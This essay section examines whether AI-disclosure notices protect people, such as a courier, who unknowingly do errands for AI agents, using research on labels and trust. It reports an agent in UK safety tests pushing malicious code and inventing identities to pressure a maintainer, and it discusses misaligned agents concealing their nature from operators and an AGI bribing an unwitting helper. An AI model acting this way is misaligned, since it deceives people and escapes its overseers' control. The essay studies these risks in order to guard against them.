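Disclosure would be most valuable if it made people refuse harmful requests in particular. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 1,817 participants roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice beforehand reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying.

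Others first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the texts came from people and some from GPT-J, a freely available language model that the researchers had trained further on the human texts. The encouragement to be honest had no effect. The AI's encouragement to cheat raised the average report to 4.59 when participants didn't know who had written it and to 4.61 when they knew it was an AI, both about 15 percent above the average without advice. Human advice had much the same effect as the AI's, whether or not participants knew its source. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes a similar, earlier experiment with OpenAI's weaker GPT-2, in which dishonest advice also increased cheating among people who knew it came from an AI.

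The participants who didn't know the source were not quite in the courier's position, because the researchers had told them there was an even chance that it was an AI. Comparing people who knew their advice came from a human with people who knew it came from an AI avoids that problem, and the difference is still negligible. A bigger limitation is that the participants who cheated knew they were cheating and kept the proceeds, while the courier thinks he is doing an honest job.

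Lanz, Briker and Gerpott reached a different result in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* (2023). Across four experiments with 1,701 people, participants were consistently less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The fourth experiment used real incentives, so the result doesn't rest only on what people said they would do. The difference seems to be partly because people see less of a mind in an AI, which the researchers tested by making one AI supervisor seem to have more of a mind than another. Age and a person's general tendency to comply without arguing also mattered.

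The two sets of results can both be right. The advice to cheat gave people an excuse for something profitable that many already wanted to do, and that excuse works whether it comes from a person or an AI. An order from a boss depends more on the boss's authority, and people may be less willing to accept a machine's authority when the order is plainly wrong. This would also fit the coin experiment, where the rule was pointless but nobody had a moral reason to break it.

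People often refuse openly dishonest instructions from other humans too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how human and AI agents responded to a person's written instructions. When the person asked for outright cheating, the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though they would have earned more by obeying.

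That is encouraging about couriers, but it depends on the courier seeing the dishonest instruction. In the misuse version of the story, the thief gives that instruction to Sam, and Sam gives the courier only two addresses and a deadline. The thief may also find it easier to ask a machine. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, spoke of a "convenient moral distance" in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, and suggested that people may ask an AI for things they wouldn't ask of another person. With an agent in the middle, no human worker receives the instruction they would have had the best reason to refuse, and a notice that Sam is an AI doesn't change that.

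### Why the label matters in some cases

Much of the difference between these results is probably due to what people lose by refusing. Customers who hung up on the sales bot lost nothing, and a player who stopped cooperating could gain by it. The courier loses a fee and perhaps his standing on the platform, so he is likely to refuse only if the label gives him a reason that matters more to him than $45.

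To change how a courier acts, the label also has to bear on something he cares about. A customer choosing a financial product may reasonably want a knowledgeable and sympathetic adviser, so it matters to her whether she is talking to a bot. A courier mainly wants a correct address and prompt payment, and an AI can provide both. He has reason to care about the AI's role because nobody may know what the parcel is for, or because a human may be hiding behind the agent, but he won't learn of either possibility from a one-line notice.

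Some couriers won't understand the words "AI agent." *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) found that most of the Indian gig workers asked were unfamiliar with AI. Others had heard of it but didn't know whether companies use it. One said that he had heard of AI but that his company did not use it, and another thought companies should use AI to allocate orders. Delivery apps already send people from one address to another without a human dispatcher, so a courier may well see little difference when the client is an AI. That reaction is sensible if the AI is working as intended, but not if it is misaligned.

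Most important, the courier has only the label to go on. Lanz and colleagues gave people a visibly unethical instruction, so participants could consider that along with the fact that it came from an AI. Nothing in Sam's message looks unethical. If disclosure mostly makes people quicker to refuse what already looks wrong, it will do little against a harmful plan that an agent has split into innocent-looking errands. It could do more where the job itself is odd. In the TaskRabbit test, for example, the worker was already suspicious about the puzzles and might have stopped if GPT-4 had answered honestly.

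### Trusting an AI too much, or cheating it

Disclosure could also make a helper more compliant, because people sometimes defer to a machine they know is unreliable. In a simulation of life-or-death decisions, about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). The researchers had warned them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. The warning failed even though it was much more explicit than "This message comes from an AI agent", but the result doesn't show that a human adviser would have swayed fewer people.

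An AI's instructions can carry authority simply because an employer has adopted the system. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose tasks an AI coordinated described a "presumption of correctness" around its output, which made it hard to do anything else. They had been able to question human managers or negotiate with them, but had fewer such conversations once an AI took over part of the job. A courier with a one-off client has no employer behind Sam to defer to. But if the gig platform gave Sam an official "verified AI agent" badge, the courier might take it as approval of the errand.

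People may trust an AI even when they know it is acting in its own interest. Suri and colleagues describe an experiment by Livingston and others in which participants could send some of their money to ChatGPT and had to trust it to return a fair share. They sent 54 percent on average, and 41 percent after learning that ChatGPT had instructions to act selfishly. The drop came from information about the AI's purpose, which is not included in a notice that only identifies it as an AI.

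People might also feel less responsible for what they do on an AI's orders, but the evidence for this is weak. Leib and colleagues asked participants who knew the source of their advice to divide responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). The average was 28 with an AI adviser and 27 with a human one. Zhou and colleagues found that people hold artificial partners less responsible for outcomes than human ones, which, if anything, would leave the person following the instructions with more of the responsibility. However, nobody seems to have asked people who carried out a task without knowing its purpose, and they have much better grounds for blaming whoever instructed them.

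The better-supported risk is that people treat the AI's owner worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, 128 adults imagined that a restaurant had undercharged them. Those who pictured an AI system sending the bill were less inclined to point out the mistake than those who pictured a waitress, and they felt less guilty about it. This was a small study of an imaginary bill, but it agrees with the pooled results on guilt. A courier who knows that Sam is an AI might be a little more willing to arrive late or claim a bonus he hasn't earned. That would hurt the tile importer in the ordinary version, but it could be useful in the misaligned version because it would make the agent's helpers less reliable.

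Honest operators would be more tempted to stay silent if couriers behaved like the sales customers, because a firm would then lose most of its couriers by disclosing. If couriers behaved like the players in the coin experiment, either an honest firm or a thief could disclose and lose almost none of them.

### When people stop reading the notice

All these experiments made sure that people noticed who or what they were dealing with. Suri and colleagues let nobody continue without correctly identifying who had set the rule, and repeated the information just before the task. The sales bot identified itself aloud. A courier, however, may get the same information as a grey line above a message that he reads at a traffic light. How much he takes in depends partly on where it appears, as Gausen and colleagues point out, and on how many other notices he has already seen. The results are therefore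 closer to a notice's maximum effect than to its effect in an app. If a notice changed the behaviour of 10% of the couriers who read it, but only 30% read it, it would change the behaviour of 3% of all couriers.

A notice can also lose its effect because people read it and no longer mind. The smaller drop in sales among customers who had used AI before suggests this. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, players remained reluctant to cooperate with a known bot through all 50 rounds, even when the bot kept cooperating. But those rounds took place in one sitting, and habits of this kind probably take weeks or months to form. None of these experiments followed the same people for that long.

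Familiarity might also help people notice strange requests. A courier who has done 200 ordinary errands for agents labelled as AI may be the first to notice an unusual one, but he may equally have learned to assume that jobs from AI clients are always fine. Which happens probably depends on whether he ever hears about a case that went wrong.

### The experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test the courier's situation directly by having an AI agent hire couriers on an ordinary gig platform for real deliveries, with harmless contents and normal pay. The agent would write all the messages. A random half of the couriers would see "This message comes from an AI agent" at the top of the first message, and the rest would see only Sam's name. RentAHuman wouldn't suit this test because its workers already expect AI clients.

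The errand should vary too. Half of the couriers in each group would get a plain job, and the other half a job with a warning sign, such as a request not to tell the receptionist who sent them. Comparing the four groups would show whether disclosure makes people warier of suspicious jobs in particular, makes them less willing to take any job from an AI, or has no effect. A general reluctance would hurt honest operators as much as dishonest ones without helping couriers tell them apart.

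The researchers would record how many couriers accepted the job, and how many asked what was in the parcel, contacted the firm or reported the job to the platform. Another group could see the firm's name and a phone number, which would test the effect of the European Commission's request that agents name their principal. Offering the same couriers a job every few days for several months would show whether they stop noticing the disclosure.

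Experiments on real gig workers are feasible. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) hired 450 people on Upwork over two weeks in July 2025 for a half-hour job sorting images, under the name of a registered company. It randomly varied what it told workers a reviewer would see about their reliance on AI. The workers learned the study's full purpose afterwards, and only one withdrew their data.

The courier experiment would have to be larger. Suppose about 64 percent of couriers accept the job without a notice, the same share that obeyed in the coin experiment. By a rough calculation, detecting a fall to 54 percent reliably would take about 375 couriers in each group. Finding out whether the notice has an effect ten points larger on the suspicious errand would take about 750 in each of the four groups. That is 3,000 deliveries, or $135,000 at the courier's rate. Reports to the platform would probably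 be so rare that detecting a change in them would take an even larger sample.

Half of the couriers would be dealing with an undisclosed AI, so an ethics board would have to approve the deception. In the EU, the study would also have to qualify for the AI Act's research exemption. A gig platform could run the same comparison more easily by introducing an "AI agent" label in some cities before others and counting the questions, cancellations and reports.

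## Which unwitting helpers would disclosure rules protect?

Disclosure rules would most help a courier whose client is merely careless, because a software company can supply the notice that the client never thought about. They would do little to protect a courier working for a criminal. If the agent is hiding the errand from its own operator, the courier's protection depends mainly on whether the agent can also remove the notice.

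### Four clients behind the same message

Sam's message could come from an operator who obeys the law, one who never set up any disclosure, one who hides the AI on purpose, or an agent that hides that it is an AI against its operator's wishes.

| Client | Does a rule apply? | Would a notice appear? | Would anyone notice its absence? | What would the courier do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the law | EU: yes. California: probably not | Yes in Rotterdam, perhaps not in Sacramento | Nobody in Sacramento | Deliver, knowing in Rotterdam that Sam is an AI |
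| Careless | EU: yes, for the software company. California: no | Yes, if the company built it in | Perhaps a regulator testing the product | Deliver, probably with a notice in the EU |
| Hides the AI on purpose | EU: yes. California: only if Sam also lies about the job | No | Hardly anyone | Deliver, thinking Sam is human |
| Misaligned agent | EU: probably, for the software company. California: no | Only if Sam can't avoid it | Perhaps the company, from its logs | Deliver, with a small chance of calling the firm |

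California's statute probably doesn't cover a truthful message about an errand, so an importer in Sacramento can legally let the courier go on thinking that Sam is human. In Rotterdam the courier would see a notice and, judging by the experiments on ordinary instructions, take the job anyway. That would do no harm, since the box holds tile samples. The notice would matter only if Sam made an honest mistake, such as relying on an old email and telling the courier that he had permission to use a side gate. A courier who knew that Sam was software would have a better reason to call the firm first.

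The careless importer connected her agent to the gig platform and never looked at the settings. In the EU this shouldn't matter, because the software company has to build in the disclosure notice and she would have to actively remove it. A company could inform the couriers of all its careless customers by changing one default. Those couriers may also need the notice more than a careful operator's couriers do. An importer who ignored the disclosure setting may well have ignored the spending limit and the message log too, so her agent is probably more likely to send someone on a mistaken errand. If the software company is also careless, the courier gets no notice and has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

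A thief who builds her own agent from free components is its provider under EU law, so she breaks the disclosure rule if she leaves out the notice. But the rule doesn't protect the courier, who gets the same message a human client would send and delivers the stolen phones. Someone planning a worse crime has even less reason to worry about a fine for a missing notice.

If separate software adds the firm's name and number to Sam's messages, a courier could contact the importer and alert her to her misaligned agent. But he would have to reach a human. Sam can read and answer the firm's email, so a courier who emailed to check the errand might get a confirmation from Sam. A phone line that Sam can't answer would be safer.

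### An agent that invented people

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something close to the misaligned case in its own tests. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running without its safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

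Carrier Management (2026) published a Reuters interview with a student named Demir, who had noticed the sabotage and posted a warning. Two other users replied in detail, arguing that he was wrong. He stood by his warning, and AISI later told him he had been dealing with an AI agent. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said.

Demir took dishonesty as evidence of a human, which is a reason to doubt that people will recognize a machine. But he could see that something was wrong with the code without knowing what he was dealing with, and the courier can't see inside a sealed box. Demir learned the truth only because the operator checked its records and contacted him. An importer who has never heard of the parcel wouldn't think to check its records and contact the courier.

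It is debatable how far the agent acted against its operator's wishes. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, AISI saw the deception as a by-product of agents doing their assigned task. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. These are fair points about blame, but they make little difference to the people an agent deceives. Nobody told the agent to invent people, so nobody would have broken a rule that requires intent to deceive. AISI responded by tightening its security protocols, which limits what an agent can reach but not what it tells the people it does reach.

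The best-known story of an unwitting helper is more extreme. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI, far more capable than people, that needs a human to carry out one laboratory step. It bribes or persuades someone who has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to do it. After that, it no longer needs human help.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss disclosure there, but his argument implies it would do little. He thinks such a system could succeed through almost any channel to the outside world, and a notice would close at most one of them. The system could also bribe someone who knew it was an AI. He adds that people would have to get things right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Fines and lawsuits, by contrast, punish one failure to make the next less likely. If he is right about systems that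 capable, disclosure rules are useful only against weaker ones such as Sam, which need many helpers and make mistakes.

### Following the rules and still keeping the courier in the dark

An agent can also obey a disclosure rule to the letter without the courier learning anything useful.

Suppose Sam hires a dispatcher to arrange some deliveries and tells her that it is an AI. When she messages the courier, he asks whether she is human, and she truthfully says yes. The EU's disclosure duty extends only to the dispatcher, just as it would extend only to the RentAHuman worker who phoned the library. Legislators could require such go-betweens to pass the notice on, but the burden would often fall on another gig worker.

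A parcel company is an even more ordinary relay. If the importer's AI agent books a collection through an online form, the first human involved may be the driver. He has had no conversation with anyone, so the EU's duty probably doesn't apply, yet he is carrying a parcel for an AI without knowing it. A large share of the people who move things for AI agents may be in his position, and no bot disclosure law was written with them in mind.

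A thief can use a front company to satisfy even the European Commission's request that agents name their principal. If the courier called the company, a human would answer and confirm the errand. The call would therefore reassure a courier working for a thief, although it would expose a misaligned agent.

The simplest approach is to disclose that an AI is giving the instructions but not what the job is for. This would barely hinder a thief if couriers follow an AI's ordinary instructions as willingly as the people in the coin experiment did.

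A platform can check the task as well as the client. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, based on wording and on the number and price of the places offered, and ran them over the 303 RentAHuman postings. The rules flagged 52 postings, including all 51 that the two researchers had judged abusive and one that was harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same postings, which were crude, and the rules would probably do worse on a less obvious set. Sam's message would pass all seven rules in every version of the story, because it asks only for a parcel to go from one address to another.

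### How the rules could help anyway

Disclosure rules might be worth having even if criminals ignore them, because a rule can make concealment itself an offence. To convict the importer of handling stolen goods, a prosecutor has to prove what she knew about the phones. Under a rule like the one in AB 410, the California bill that died this year, a prosecutor would only have to show that her agent contacted the courier without identifying itself, and the platform would have a copy of the message. No current law quite does this. California's existing statute requires deception about more than the use of a bot, and the EU would fine her only if she counted as the agent's provider. Removing a notice that came with the software would also be useful evidence that she had something to hide.

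A gig platform can act faster than a prosecutor because it doesn't have to show that an errand was criminal. Once the law requires agents to identify themselves, a platform can put the same duty in its terms of use and close an account that breaks it. It could also give couriers one place to report problems with an agent, which Chan and colleagues include among the systems they think agents will need. The platform could then compare reports from couriers who don't know each other, which might reveal patterns that no single courier could see.

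Notices from honest agents could also teach people to ask. A courier who has seen twenty labelled jobs knows that AI clients exist, so he need not feel foolish or rude asking whether Sam is one. This would help him most with careless operators, whose agents may answer truthfully, and much less with a thief, who can suppress the answer with one sentence of instructions. Gausen and colleagues make the related point that, without disclosure, people who could be talking to an undetectable AI at any moment may start to suspect everyone, which is tiring and unfair to the humans.

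The EU's duty on software companies also has the advantage of taking effect before anything goes wrong. An importer can't respond to a parcel she doesn't know about, but the company can install a notice before she switches the agent on. The company can also treat a missing notice as a warning. Software that recognises a harmful errand is hard to write, but it is much easier to write software that detects when a message to a new person lacks the required first line. If an agent tried to contact someone by a route that skipped the notice, its developer would have a clear reason to stop it and investigate.

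Disclosure could expose a misaligned agent even if few couriers act on it. Suppose that one courier in fifty calls the firm when he learns that Sam is an AI acting for it. One errand would then have a 2 percent chance of exposing the agent, but a plan that needed 50 errands would have a 64 percent chance of prompting at least one call, if each courier decided independently. Splitting a job into small pieces keeps each worker ignorant, but it also increases the number of people who might call. The real chance would be lower, because an agent could learn which couriers ask questions and stop hiring them. The calculation also doesn't apply to a front company, where all the calls would reach someone involved in the scheme.

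### What people infer from a missing label

One objection to disclosure rules is that the importer sending tile samples would comply and the thief wouldn't, so most notices would appear on errands that were safe anyway. The rules would then be weak but harmless, unless couriers start to assume that a message without a notice comes from a human. Research on labels for news and pictures suggests that they might.

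Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans a mix of true and false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. Participants who saw no warnings gave the false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warnings lowered that rating to 0.187 for the headlines that carried them, but raised it to 0.229 for the other false headlines. Of the participants asked, 21.5 percent thought someone had checked and verified the headlines without a warning.

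The team also showed mathematically that this response is rational, because if some false items carry a warning, an item without one is a little more likely to be true. The same was true on the courier's invented platform once half of the agents carried IDs. People go wrong if they raise their confidence by more than the labels justify.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people were asked which headlines they would share. When there were no stamps, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When most of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of the stamped ones and 36.2 percent of the unstamped ones, even though the instructions had explained that a headline without a stamp might not have been checked. A line in a gig app's help pages saying that unlabelled clients may still be AI would therefore probably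 not be enough to stop workers from assuming those clients are human.

Labels on AI-generated pictures seem to have a similar but smaller effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and labelled three of the six that had AI-generated or altered images. The labels made people trust the labelled images less and the rest slightly more, with the increase about a fifth the size of the decrease. The increase came mostly from genuine photographs. It was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images, the closest equivalent to Sam, though the study was too small to rule out an effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

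Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether AI labels make people think harder about what they see. The 1,354 participants judged 24 posts that paired real or AI-generated images with true or false claims. Labels made people slightly less likely to believe false claims next to AI images, but also more likely to believe false claims next to real photographs and less likely to believe true claims next to labelled AI images. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. The researchers warn that deceivers might deliberately avoid labels to look more credible. They also cite an earlier study of AI labels on news headlines that found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the kind of content.

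These experiments measured belief in headlines and pictures, not job offers. The effect on the courier would probably be small at first, because he already assumes that Sam is human. Later, as AI clients become common, couriers might grow warier of messages like Sam's, but partial labelling could prevent this by reassuring them whenever the label is missing.

The two objections to disclosure partly conflict. If couriers ignore the notice because they don't mind being paid by an AI, they have little reason to behave differently when it is missing. If they do care, a missing notice could mislead them, but a notice that appears would also protect them. A rule could do serious harm only if couriers were wary of labelled clients and too trusting of the others, while most dangerous agents went unlabelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that combination of wariness and trust, at least with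 pictures, so it is a realistic possibility.

Wariness of clients labelled as AI would also hurt the honest ones. In an experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people read identical Airbnb host profiles and trusted those attributed to an AI less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. An ordinary gig platform has such a mixture. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites evidence that AI labels can reduce engagement on social media and notes that this could discourage disclosure. The same could happen on a gig platform, and each honest client that did not disclose would make a missing label a less reliable sign that a client is human.

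Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group of participants saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines and a "FALSE" stamp on most of the false ones. The unstamped headlines lost their advantage, and people became slightly less willing to share them than if there had been no stamps at all. With both stamps in use, a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. A gig platform could likewise mark clients it has confirmed are human and those it knows are AI agents, and show everyone else as unchecked. Sam would then appear as unchecked whenever a thief or a misaligned agent left the AI label off, provided the platform confirmed the human at each job.
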